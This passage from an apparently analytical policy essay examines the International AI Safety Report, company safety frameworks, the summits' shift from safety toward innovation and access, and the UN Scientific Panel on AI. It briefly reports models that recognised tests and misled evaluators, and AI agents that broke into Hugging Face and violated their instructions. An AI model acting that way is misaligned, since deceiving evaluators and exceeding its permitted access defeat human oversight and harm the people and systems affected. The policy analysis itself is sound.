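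The announcement does not mention the report, which is odd. Bengio and colleagues had published their update on safeguards two weeks before, and an earlier update had described models that recognised tests and misled evaluators. Few findings seem more important to a network for measurement and evaluation. Adam Beaumont, who is quoted in the announcement, was then interim director of the institute that coordinates the network and provides the report's secretariat.

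The network's work may have changed less than its new name suggests. Testing was already central when the network launched, and the report found that reliable tests were missing. Before the New Delhi summit, the members discussed which evaluation practices they agreed on and which questions were still open, as UK AISI describes in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They later met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice, which UK AISI introduces in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Both posts begin with trust and adoption as the reasons for the work. UK AISI's staff could easily have carried ideas from the report into the network without citing it, but a shared interest in testing is not evidence that they did.

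### Does the report monitor the promises?

By the second report, the companies' frameworks had become part of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues say that 16 developers signed the commitments in Seoul and that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Their table lists 12 frameworks, the risks each one covers, and what the company says it will do at each level of risk. They also report that several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because the developers could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

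The table is a useful record, and no summit declaration contains anything like it. It shows, for example, that OpenAI tracks AI systems' ability to improve themselves and that Cohere's framework covers discrimination and insecure code. But the report does not systematically check every signatory against what it signed, name those that fell short or follow up with them later, as monitoring would require.

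Ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework and six had not. The figures of 16 and 12 can wrongly suggest that only four had not, because the 12 companies in the table include Nvidia and Magic, which were not among the original 16. Of all 20 signatories, eight are missing from the table, and the chapter on risk management does not name them. The 12 companies are the same ones METR had counted in March 2025, so the count seems to reflect a rush around the Paris deadline more than steady growth since.

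Bengio and colleagues write that there is still too little evidence on how far companies keep their voluntary commitments. External checks are rare because most frameworks are new, companies publish little about how they apply them, and no standard outside audit exists. The writers could not easily gather this evidence themselves, since they have no power to demand a company's internal test results. Nine of the original 16 signatories were also on the list of industry reviewers who commented on the draft. Their comments help to get the details right, but a monitor would need more distance from the companies it was checking.

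An annual report also goes out of date quickly. The second report describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but version 3.0 appeared in the same month as the report, and METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions since then, the latest being 3.4.

The safety institutes' network could have done more of this work. Before its launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged its members to seek agreement on good practice, and suggested company safety frameworks in particular. With an agreed standard, the institutes could have judged each framework and Bengio's team could have reported the results.

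Legislators have gone further than the summits. Bengio and colleagues note that California now has transparency requirements for safety frameworks, and that the European Union has a code of practice to help developers comply with its AI Act. Mistral, which METR had listed as having no safety framework, had signed the EU code by December 2025.

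## Why did the summits move from safety toward innovation and adoption?

The summits moved toward innovation and adoption mostly because their hosts chose that agenda. France was planning a summit about openness and innovation months before Donald Trump won the US presidential election, and within weeks of Bletchley, India had hosted a meeting that produced a more pro-innovation declaration. American influence better explains the last step, in New Delhi, where the word "safety" disappeared, though no published draft proves that influence. Competition for investment and the growing number of signatories probably made it easier for the hosts to change the agenda.

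### What changed in the texts

The table shows how often four words occur in the main texts of the four summits, as published by the UK government (Bletchley), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (Seoul), the French presidency (Paris) and India's Ministry of External Affairs (New Delhi).

| Summit and text | Endorsers | Length in words | "Safety" | "Risk" | "Innovation" | "Access" |
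|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley 2023: Declaration | 28 countries, EU | 1,130 | 12 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| AI Seoul Summit, 2024: leaders' Declaration | 10 countries, EU | 680 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| AI Seoul Summit, 2024: Statement of Intent | 10 countries, EU | 430 | 14 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AI Seoul Summit, 2024: ministers' statement | 27 countries, EU | 1,770 | 20 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| AI Action Summit, Paris 2025: Statement | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | 800 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
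| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi 2026: Declaration | 90 countries, EU, one UN agency | 890 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The counts cover the body of each text, excluding titles, headings, footnotes and lists of endorsers. They include plurals and hyphenated compounds, such as "risks" and "pro-innovation", but not related words such as "safe", "innovative" and "accessible". Words within names also count, such as "Safety" in "AI Safety Summit". Lengths are approximate.

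Governments used "safety" about 11 times per thousand words at Bletchley and again in the ministers' statement in Seoul. The rate fell to five in Paris and zero in New Delhi. The rate for "innovation" doubled from about two per thousand words at Bletchley to four in the Seoul ministers' statement, and has not risen since. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, a 2025 analysis of how technology executives talk about AI, also places the first sign of the change in Seoul, where innovation joined the agenda.

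The New Delhi text stands out from the earlier ones for its use of "access" and "adoption". It uses "innovation" no more frequently than they do. "Adoption" appears six times in the New Delhi text, five of them about the adoption of AI, and never in the Bletchley Declaration.

Word counts can overstate or understate how much a text deals with a topic. One of the 20 uses of "safety" in the ministers' statement is in the phrase "social safety nets", which has nothing to do with AI risk, and one of the four uses in the Paris text is in the name of the Bletchley summit. The Statement of Intent is entirely about AI safety but contains the word "risk" only once. At Bletchley, governments did not use the word "access", but they mentioned the digital divide and wanted to help developing countries build AI capacity.

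The shift also appears in the declarations' titles. The leaders' text in Seoul was called the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), whereas the Paris title had the words "inclusive and sustainable". The signatories in Paris still wrote that AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy". Those in New Delhi kept "secure" and "trustworthy" but dropped "safe".

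The counts also don't measure how strong a sentence is. A single reference at Bletchley to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" is stronger than several mentions of safety institutes. Company pledges, working-group papers and the discussions in the sessions are not included in the counts.

The pattern is still too clear to be an accident of drafting. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy, also compared the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations and found neither "risk" nor "safety" in the New Delhi text. Any explanation has to account for changes that came at different summits. Innovation was added at Seoul, the Paris text cut most of the space given to safety, and the New Delhi text dropped the word "safety" and gave more space to access.

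### France and India set their priorities early

The strongest support for the view that the host decides a summit's focus comes from July 2024. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, published that month, Pouget (2024) wrote that France had already "deprioritized" the frontier risks emphasized at Bletchley in favour of its own vision of openness and innovation. He thought this vision was at least partly a response to the American and British habit of treating AI as a security problem.

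Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, described her plans the same month in Haddad's podcast *Anne Bouverot, President Macron's Special Envoy for AI, calls for action* (2024). She praised the first two summits for securing voluntary commitments, but wanted to "stop just doing incremental voluntary commitments and move to concrete actions", according to the Audioboom transcript. She also wanted the conversation to be open to more than "the happy few". Public-interest AI was one of her main subjects.

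The organisers made trust in AI one of the summit programme's five themes. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists the others as public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. The groups preparing the programme had met since summer 2024. Bouverot's complaint about voluntary commitments could instead have led to a stricter safety agenda, perhaps including the agreed risk thresholds that France had signed up to develop two months earlier.

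In the AI Action Summit press kit, the organisers called safety and security "central to trust", and they considered trust a condition for public-interest AI. They still valued safety, but mainly as a means to public-interest AI.

French policy had begun to change even earlier. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that in late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act, about 18 months after proposing to extend the Act to such models. In between, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Kraus thinks company lobbying probably played a part in the broader change too.

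India also showed an early preference for innovation. In December 2023, it hosted ministers from 29 countries in the Global Partnership on AI. *AI Safety* (2024), a paper critical of the enthusiasm for AI safety, finds their declaration more pro-innovation than Bletchley's and interprets it as implying that some compromises on safety might be necessary. India also had domestic reasons to focus its 2026 summit on adoption. According to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), automation threatened jobs in the country's outsourcing industry, and the government wanted to show that India could offer an alternative to American and Chinese technology.

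But the choice of hosts for the AI summits cannot explain why other international groups changed in the same way. Canada hosted the G7 summit in June 2025, and Kraus found that the leaders' statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". Two years earlier, the G7 had produced a code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological threats. NATO published a plan in 2025 that emphasised the need to "win the technology adoption race".

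India's record also makes it harder to explain why the word "safety" disappeared completely, when it might have been expected only to get less space. The December 2023 declaration still used "safe" as its first adjective for good AI. India had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the ministers' statement in Seoul, and its working group for the 2026 summit was called "Safe and Trusted AI".

### How much did the United States change the agenda?

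Kraus puts the Trump administration first among the causes of the wider shift. The administration saw foreign technology rules as a threat to American companies and was prepared to respond to some with tariffs. Leaders trying to calm trade or defence disputes with Washington had a reason not to start another over AI. Kraus also reports that some Republicans believe "AI safety" is a cover for left-wing policies on subjects such as misinformation and diversity. If American officials shared that belief, the phrase alone could have led them to withhold support from a declaration.

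The shift at Paris began too early to be explained by the change of American administration. Pouget described France's change of priorities more than three months before the American election, and the draft of 30 January 2025 already had the final wording on safety. Officials might have toned down earlier drafts in anticipation of the new administration, but if so, the United States still did not sign. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* presents the new American stance as gaining international support in Paris, but this overlooks the roughly 60 governments and organisations that signed a statement the United States rejected.

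The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that Britain had also changed government, with Keir Starmer's Labour replacing the government that started the summits. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, sees both the UK and the US turning towards national security and domestic law. So by February 2025, the two governments that had promoted the safety agenda had both changed their approach to it.

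American influence is a more plausible explanation for New Delhi. The working group's name began with "Safe", but the Declaration's heading is "Secure and Trusted AI". Brookings points out that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also uses the terms "secure" and "trustworthy". The drafters could have borrowed this vocabulary to get the United States to sign, and it did endorse the text.

The change of words may have other sources. The UK had replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute a year earlier, and it too endorsed the Declaration after refusing to sign in Paris. The US government also still used the word "safe" in official guidance of April 2025, quoted by Brookings, which tells federal agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". The American explanation is therefore plausible for New Delhi but unproven, and it explains the choice of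 words better than it explains India's decision to build a summit around access.

### Competition for investment

The day before the Paris summit opened, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI infrastructure, according to the European Policy Centre. RUSI called the summit "a successful fundraiser". CEPA describes governments competing to fund computing power and bring AI into industry fastest. Investment announcements continued in New Delhi, where Ashwini Vaishnaw claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX (2026).

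Governments had reason to think they were falling behind. Kraus cites an estimate that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China had 15 per cent. A country with a share of the remaining tenth could see strict rules as a threat to the little industry it had. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) describes competition and economic growth as the new focus of the Paris summit.

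Investment explains the speeches and the guest list better than it explains the declarations. Leaders announced investments separately from the negotiated texts, and an investor in a data centre would probably not withdraw because governments had agreed to study biological risks. Most of the 90 countries in New Delhi were not serious contenders for the largest projects and had other reasons to want a summit about adoption.

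### Did more countries mean less safety?

One reason was countries' desire for development. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, found that every national strategy in its sample emphasised development, while attention to safety was uneven and mostly focused on near-term risks. Nigeria connects AI to its aim of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be a hub for the continent. Brookings similarly attributes the summits' shift to a widespread wish to take part in AI and a fear of being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that do not suit local needs.

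The demand for development helps to explain why the summits added access to their agenda, but not why they moved away from safety. Governments that wanted development had previously accepted both subjects. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, for example, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the ministers' statement in Seoul, the two texts that discussed risk most. A country that imports AI for its hospitals needs an affordable system and also some assurance that the system will not fail or help an attacker.

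A separate explanation is that a host seeking more signatories has to satisfy more governments. CEPA argues that New Delhi's breadth was deliberate, since the Declaration creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined in the days after 21 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Chatham House thought the event was too crowded to make progress on international governance, and Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* predicted that the lack of focus would make concrete results unlikely.

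The number of countries involved does not fully explain the change, however. In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly, with 193 members, adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI by consensus, so a text can keep the word "safe" with far more supporters than the New Delhi Declaration had. The G7, with seven members, dropped "safety" a year later. The newcomers to the summits also did not outvote the founders. Of the 28 countries that warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley in 2023, all except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the 2026 New Delhi Declaration, which does not contain the word "risk".

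The early summits also managed their size by using two tracks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions for governing advanced AI, describes a large track that included China and a smaller one for allies of the United States. In Seoul, leaders on the smaller track agreed on the Statement of Intent. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi focused on one main text for everybody. This was again the hosts' decision, and it made the number of signatories matter more than it had in Seoul.

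### Did safety work move elsewhere?

Much of the technical work continued in smaller settings. Tech Policy Press notes that the British and American safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in late 2024. Kraus lists further cooperation in 2025, including an agreement between the British and Canadian institutes and a first AI dialogue between the UK and China. China had launched its own safety institute just before the Paris summit, according to GIGA.

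Safety researchers also organised around the summits. Pfefferkorn, quoted by Stanford HAI, had the impression that safety research at the Paris side events had become deeper and more varied. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that events outside the main programme in New Delhi had become more formal gathering places for people working on AI ethics and safety.

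There are good arguments for this division of labour. Experts can spend two days comparing test methods, which heads of government cannot do. Chatham House argues that scientist-led venues can build trust between rival countries, and cites the International AI Safety Report as one example. Solutions that work in a small group could later go to a larger summit for wider support.

But no government announced that it was handing safety over to other bodies, and those bodies were changing too. The UK and the US both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. The US also told its institute to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation, and the UK institute said it would no longer work on bias. Tech Policy Press defends the UK's name change, arguing that the old name wrongly suggested a preoccupation with human extinction.

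*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), a paper about the limits of testing, discusses the renaming of the institutes and the summits together. It finds that each change had an independent cause, but that both moved away from treating pre-release checks for catastrophic risks as the main public concern. That is a fair reading of the names and official remits, though a changed name is weak evidence of what an institute's staff do every day.

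Some safety work could not move from the summits to specialised bodies. An institute can measure whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but only governments can agree on how much help is unacceptable. Governments promised proposals on that question at the Seoul summit, but the promise lapsed in Paris and no specialised body took it over.

### Retreat or broadening?

People who call the change a retreat point to what governments stopped doing. The European Policy Centre complained that the Paris statement had no substantial commitments on safety even though the finished report had just come out. Kraus worries about losing time, because agreements between countries with different interests can take years and the technology may advance before they are reached. If a serious incident happened, governments would have to improvise without shared institutions or ways to check that others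 had kept their commitments.

Kraus also gives the best argument for waiting, which is that rules written now may not suit later systems. For example, a law that requires one round of tests before release might miss changes in a model that keeps learning while people use it. This is a reason to delay detailed regulation, but governments can still discuss risk in the meantime, and declarations consist mostly of discussion.

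Some see the change as a broadening of the summits to include what Bletchley left out. CADE's *Paris AI Action Summit shifts focus to innovation, employment, and public good* welcomes the attention to jobs, consumer protection and open models as pragmatic. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports agreement that Paris made more room for competing visions of AI, but also concern about a push towards deregulation. India opened the New Delhi summit to the public and included many governments that had not taken part in the first summit. Balaraman Ravindran's defence of the Indian summit takes a similar view.

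Alanoca and Okolo doubt that the agenda broadened as much as the attendance. They write that civil society groups were left out of the main discussions on the day the heads of technology companies attended, and that a panel raising this problem was held in a distant room in the last slot of the last day. Questions about who holds power over AI and who answers for harm received little attention. In their view, the New Delhi summit continued the Paris summit's move toward innovation and national champions. This criticism weakens the claim that the summit met most countries' needs, though Alanoca and Okolo never thought the safety summits met those needs either.

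The text agreed in Seoul broadened the agenda, since ministers added innovation and inclusivity and still wrote more about risk than anyone had before. The New Delhi text did not, because governments added access but removed risk. The events around the summits came closer to a real broadening, since a visitor to New Delhi could hear about farming, language technology and loss of control in the same week.

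The summits could have kept safety on the agenda while also covering innovation and adoption. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), whose analysis looks ahead to the Paris summit, recommends keeping the governance of advanced AI either as the single theme or as a permanent core track. With a core track, governments would have returned to the same safety questions at every summit, and each host could have chosen the rest of its programme. No host set one up, which may have been because it would have slightly limited the host's freedom.

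Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027 and, according to CEPA, the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. If the host influences the agenda as much as it appears to have done in France, the agenda could change again in Geneva. According to a Brookings briefing (2026), G7 leaders met executives of frontier AI companies at Évian in the summer of 2026, so the AI summits are no longer the only place where national leaders and these executives meet.

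### The report's evidence grew as the agenda moved away

Over the same period, the report's account of the dangers became more concrete. Its findings on biological weapons and hacking were thin and mixed in the interim report but firmer by 2026. Chatham House mentioned the growing evidence of danger in its comment on the New Delhi summit, but that evidence did not set the agenda.

The report's evidence of risk may have had less effect because evidence of AI's benefits was growing too. Kraus mentions rising company revenues, studies that found productivity gains, and polls showing that people in several countries had become more optimistic about AI products. A minister in 2026 could see a tutoring system or a translation tool at work, while an AI-assisted biological attack remained a possibility described in a report.

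There is little sign that Bengio changed the report to follow the summits. He kept "safety" in the title, and he narrowed the scope in 2026 while the summits were taking on more subjects.

Some changes of emphasis match the hosts' interests. The first report added a discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and came out before a summit where France promoted openness. The second report includes figures on how unevenly people use AI around the world, a subject related to India's agenda. Both were also important developments in the field, so Bengio had reason to cover them whichever country was hosting.

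India was preparing a summit with working groups on inclusion and energy use, and the report's narrower scope made it less useful for both. The edition published for Paris had more evidence on bias and AI's environmental impact.

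## Is the United Nations panel taking the report's place?

So far, the UN Scientific Panel has not taken over the International AI Safety Report's work of gathering technical evidence on the most advanced systems. The panel's first publication, in July 2026, cites the Safety Report eight times. But governments may find the panel easier to name in agreed texts, because the UN's members created it and a UN forum hears its findings every year. In Paris in February 2025, they named the panel before it had any members but did not mention the Safety Report, which was already available.

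### Why governments could name a panel that did not exist

The UN's timetable makes the choice in Paris seem less odd. In September 2024, UN members agreed to the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital cooperation that included creating a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They still had to settle how both would work. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) records consultations with member states on 17 January and 19 February 2025, before and after the Paris summit.

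Governments in Paris were therefore reaffirming a promise they were still negotiating. Nobody had to argue for including it, whereas a sentence on the Safety Report would have needed a sponsor.

The negotiations in New York took several more months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, gives the panel 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years. Each year they must publish a summary of existing research on AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts", and they may add shorter briefs on particular themes. Their work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is close to the Safety Report's ban on recommendations.

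The UN Secretary-General proposes 40 panel members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Governments may nominate candidates. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their independence.

Governments also limited the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. The panel reads this limit broadly, treating even the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate when it involves the military domain.

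The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. The panel must present its report there, which guarantees the report the first level of use, presentation at the event. The Safety Report has had to seek this from each summit host. The resolution does not oblige governments to do anything with the panel's findings. The Dialogue's two co-chairs write a summary in their own names, much as the UK did after Bletchley. In 2027 they must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI.

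### Who opposed the panel?

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which means that no government insisted on one, though some may have been unenthusiastic.

The appointment of the panel's members in February 2026 was more contentious. According to press accounts, the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American vote is consistent with the country's objection to global AI governance in New Delhi the same month. The United States had also declined to back the second Safety Report within the previous few weeks.

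Two Americans nevertheless sit on the UN panel, because members do not represent their governments. The 2026 Safety Report has no American nominee. The UN's arrangement has proved more resilient in this respect, since a government cannot remove its country's members by withdrawing support.

### How the two assessments compare

The table compares the UN panel with the 2026 edition of the Safety Report.

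| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | The UK, as host at Bletchley, with the support of the countries represented there | The UN General Assembly |
| Who writes | More than 100 experts contribute; the Chair has the final say | 40 members, by broad consensus |
| What governments do | Each nominates an adviser, who comments on drafts | They may propose candidates, and they appoint the members together |
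| Countries included | 29, plus the EU, the OECD and the UN | Members from 37 countries |
| Who receives it | Governments at the AI summits, if the host makes room for it | Governments at the Global Dialogue, every year |
| Subject | Emerging risks at the frontier of capabilities | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |

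Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. On the panel, unlike on the report, he does not have the final say over the wording. He needs broad agreement from colleagues who include two members each from the United States, China and Germany, one each from Russia and Iran, and eight from African countries.

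The panel's text discusses severe risks, although the need for consensus might have been expected to limit what it said about them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. One of its members is Balaraman Ravindran, who had defended the New Delhi summit's choice not to open with existential risk. Members affirm only broad agreement with the text, so he may not accept every sentence.

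The panel had far less time than the Safety Report's writers. Its members first met in March 2026 and finished in three months, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The UN's rapporteurs and three drafters from the United Nations University helped them. Bengio had a larger group for the Safety Report, including contributors from the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Apollo Research.

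Neither arrangement is permanent. The Safety Report still has no long-term host institution. The UN panel relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, and its first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The General Assembly may reconsider the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027.

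### What the panel published

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The 58-page report is short and covers seven fields, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. Much of it deals with subjects that Bengio left out of the 2026 Safety Report. It has passages on bias, privacy, AI's environmental impact, education, farming and language.

The panel describes machine translation into Tigrinya, which between seven and nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Systems have mistranslated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "antibiotics" as "insecticides". The panel also cites a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in mathematics practice than those without AI, but did worse on a later test. A tutoring version that gave hints reduced this harm. These findings are useful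 to a health or education ministry, but a reader would not look for them in a report on frontier risks.

On those frontier risks, the panel could draw on events after the Safety Report's publication in February. The panel describes Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software in the spring of 2026. The Firefox browser's developers used advanced models to help fix 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The panel gives much less space to biological weapons, which it lists among its evidence gaps. It writes that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered pathogens, but that the extent of the danger is still poorly understood.

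The panel lists the Safety Report three times among its 386 references, twice for the 2026 edition and once for the first key update. It cites these entries eight times in total, on matters such as the progress of mathematical reasoning, the reliance of safety testing on developers' goodwill, and the misuse of open models. It never names the Safety Report in its text.

The panel also adopted the "evidence dilemma", Bengio's phrase from the first Safety Report. It explains the idea in its executive summary and later cites the 2026 Safety Report for it. The distinctive phrase and the citation are strong evidence that the Safety Report influenced the panel, and no summit declaration contains anything comparable. They are weaker evidence that the Safety Report had persuaded outsiders, because Bengio helped to lead both groups.

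The UN panel was less generous when it explained why it was needed, calling earlier assessments "valuable but limited by geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity" without saying which ones it meant. The Safety Report has appeared before every summit since Bletchley, so it would be harsh to say it lacks continuity. It would be fairer to call it geographically limited, because most UN members have never had a nominee on its advisory panel.

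Press coverage gave the Safety Report even less recognition. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters story, calls the panel's work "the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI". This is true only if "global" means commissioned by the UN's members. Otherwise the interim Safety Report has the better claim, as it came out two years earlier with advisers nominated by 30 countries.

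### How governments received it in Geneva

António Guterres introduced the panel's report with Bengio and Ressa, who joined by video. "We can no longer say we did not know," he said (United Nations, 2026). Governments at the summits had had access to the Safety Report's findings since May 2024, but for the many countries outside the Safety Report, the panel's report was the first assessment produced under an authority they shared.

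The Global Dialogue met for the first time on 6 and 7 July in Geneva. According to ITU, participants discussed the panel's findings in four thematic groups, and Guterres highlighted the speed of AI development, the concentration of power and the persuasiveness of AI-made falsehoods. The panel's findings had a stronger presentation there than the Safety Report had in Paris. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, describes the panel's report as evidence on which governments can base policy.

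In UN interviews republished by allAfrica, Bengio and the two diplomats who co-chaired the Dialogue emphasized different concerns. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the co-chairs, said AI could be "a great equalizer", but reported that developing countries feared falling too far behind to catch up. The other co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, spoke of countries still struggling with connectivity. The co-chairs' concerns resemble those behind the New Delhi agenda, but at the Dialogue governments were considering them alongside a scientific account of AI's dangers.

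It is unclear whether any delegation cited the Safety Report in Geneva. A delegate preparing for the Dialogue had little reason to look for it, because the panel's report was the official document and already contained several of the Safety Report's findings.

Governments had another chance to use either assessment after the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditing. The same month, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Neither agreement is known to cite the Safety Report or the UN panel. Either would have been relevant, since both groups of scientists had warned about agents that violate their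 instructions, and the panel had written that rules on liability and incident reporting needed to account for such agents.

### What is planned for 2027

The AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027 is separate from the UN Dialogue held there in July 2026. On 15 June 2026, the United Nations (2026) announced that the next Dialogue would be held in New York in May 2027. Mila wrote in early July that the panel's next annual report would inform that Dialogue.

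The Safety Report's timetable is less certain. If the third full report follows the pattern of earlier editions, it will come out shortly before the Geneva summit, and Bengio would then be leading two major assessments in the same year. The UN panel's next report will be fuller than its preliminary one, so the two assessments could overlap more.

### Complement or replacement?

Bengio has so far arranged the work as though the two assessments need each other. He narrowed the 2026 Safety Report partly to make room for the UN panel, which then took up several of the subjects he had dropped. Publishing one report in February and the other in July also leaves enough time for new evidence to appear between them. The panel's task is to summarise existing research, so it can draw on the Safety Report's detailed review of frontier risks. Mila reports that the co-chairs described the panel's report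 as a common baseline for governments everywhere, whereas the Safety Report examines the most capable models in depth.

One argument that the panel is displacing the report is that a drafter who wants to mention the science of AI needs only one reference, and a UN body is the safest choice for a text that 60 or 90 countries must accept. An official who reads only the panel's summary could learn about deceptive models and unreliable tests without finding out that the Safety Report exists. The two reports also compete for the attention of the same ministries and the time of some of the same experts. The panel described the AI summits, the Safety Report's main audience, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It proposed a UN platform for continuous discussion instead, although it called this platform "complementary" to the summits.

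Only one summit text, the Paris statement, offers evidence that the panel is displacing the report. In New Delhi a year later, Guterres promoted the new panel in person and presented science as "an accelerator for solutions", according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance*, but the New Delhi Declaration names neither the panel nor the report. UN backing had made the panel easy to mention in Paris, but it was not enough to get the panel into the declaration when the host wanted a text about its own projects.

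If the panel replaced the Safety Report, the greatest loss would probably be coverage of weapons. The UN's members kept military AI off the panel's agenda, and the panel has so far treated biological misuse mainly as a gap in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues examined biological misuse at length in February's Safety Report. A government deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards against it would still have to turn to that report.

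## Why did a commission from the summits not secure the report a place in their texts?

The commission required Bengio's team to deliver a report in time for the next summit, but it did not require anyone to respond to it. A mention therefore depended on a host who wanted one or another government willing to ask for one, and there is no record of either after Seoul. British co-hosting probably helped in Seoul, although the political changes between May 2024 and February 2025 would explain the difference after Seoul equally well.

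### The three summits compared

| | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | Interim report | First report | Second report |
| Days from publication until governments met | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Did the UK, which commissioned the report, co-host? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the United States back the edition? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Known draft from just after publication | None | 30 January, one day after | 10 February, seven days after |
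| Did governments name the report in an agreed text? | Yes, in two | No | No |

Late publication is unlikely to have been the main cause. Governments named the report twice in Seoul, where it came out only four days before they met, but did not name it in Paris or New Delhi, where they had 12 and 16 days. (The New Delhi event opened three days before governments met, but the gap is still longer than in Paris if counted from the opening.) Nor did governments leave the report out because an edition was unfinished. In Seoul they named the interim report, and in the same paragraph they looked forward to a final version that did not exist yet.

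Timing matters more for including the report's findings than for mentioning the report, because a drafter can name a report without reading it but needs the text to repeat a finding. By the time the report came out, the talks were well under way. For New Delhi, the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) lists an EU paper on preparing a declaration dated 15 January, 19 days before the report's publication. A week after publication, the declaration was almost final.

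Even so, governments could still comment in those last days. According to the Council of the European Union, EU governments approved the Paris statement on the evening of 6 February 2025, eight days after the first report appeared. Italy attached a reservation about the planned platform for public-interest AI because it thought too few details were available. It could have raised the report in the same way, citing its agreement in Seoul to use such assessments to guide its policies, but it did not.

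A lack of American backing does not explain the omission in Paris, because the United States backed the first report. The change of government in Washington may explain it, since Bengio's team had finished writing under the Biden administration and Donald Trump took office nine days before publication. If so, American backing for the report was secondary.

British co-hosting is consistent with all three cases. In the week of the Seoul summit, UK AISI, which ran the report's secretariat, presented the report as one of its own "products", along with its testing software, Inspect. In the text published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, ministers commend the UK and South Korea as co-chairs "on the agendas of safety, and sustainability and resilience". They name the report in the next paragraph, which British officials probably helped to draft.

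British co-hosting could explain why the report was named in Seoul, but so could anything else present only there. Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden were still in office, safety came first on the agenda, and fewer governments had to agree on the wording. Three summits are too few to tell these explanations apart. A summit about adoption with the UK as co-host, or one about safety without the UK as co-host, would help, but neither has taken place. If governments name the report in Geneva in 2027, that will at least show that British co-hosting was not necessary.

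Even in Seoul, where the UK co-hosted the summit, leaders named the report in the annex but not in the main Declaration. The UK also took part in the other two summits and could have proposed a sentence about the report at either. The comparison therefore supports a more modest claim, that the report needed a sponsor and that a host is in the best position to be one.

### What the commission left out

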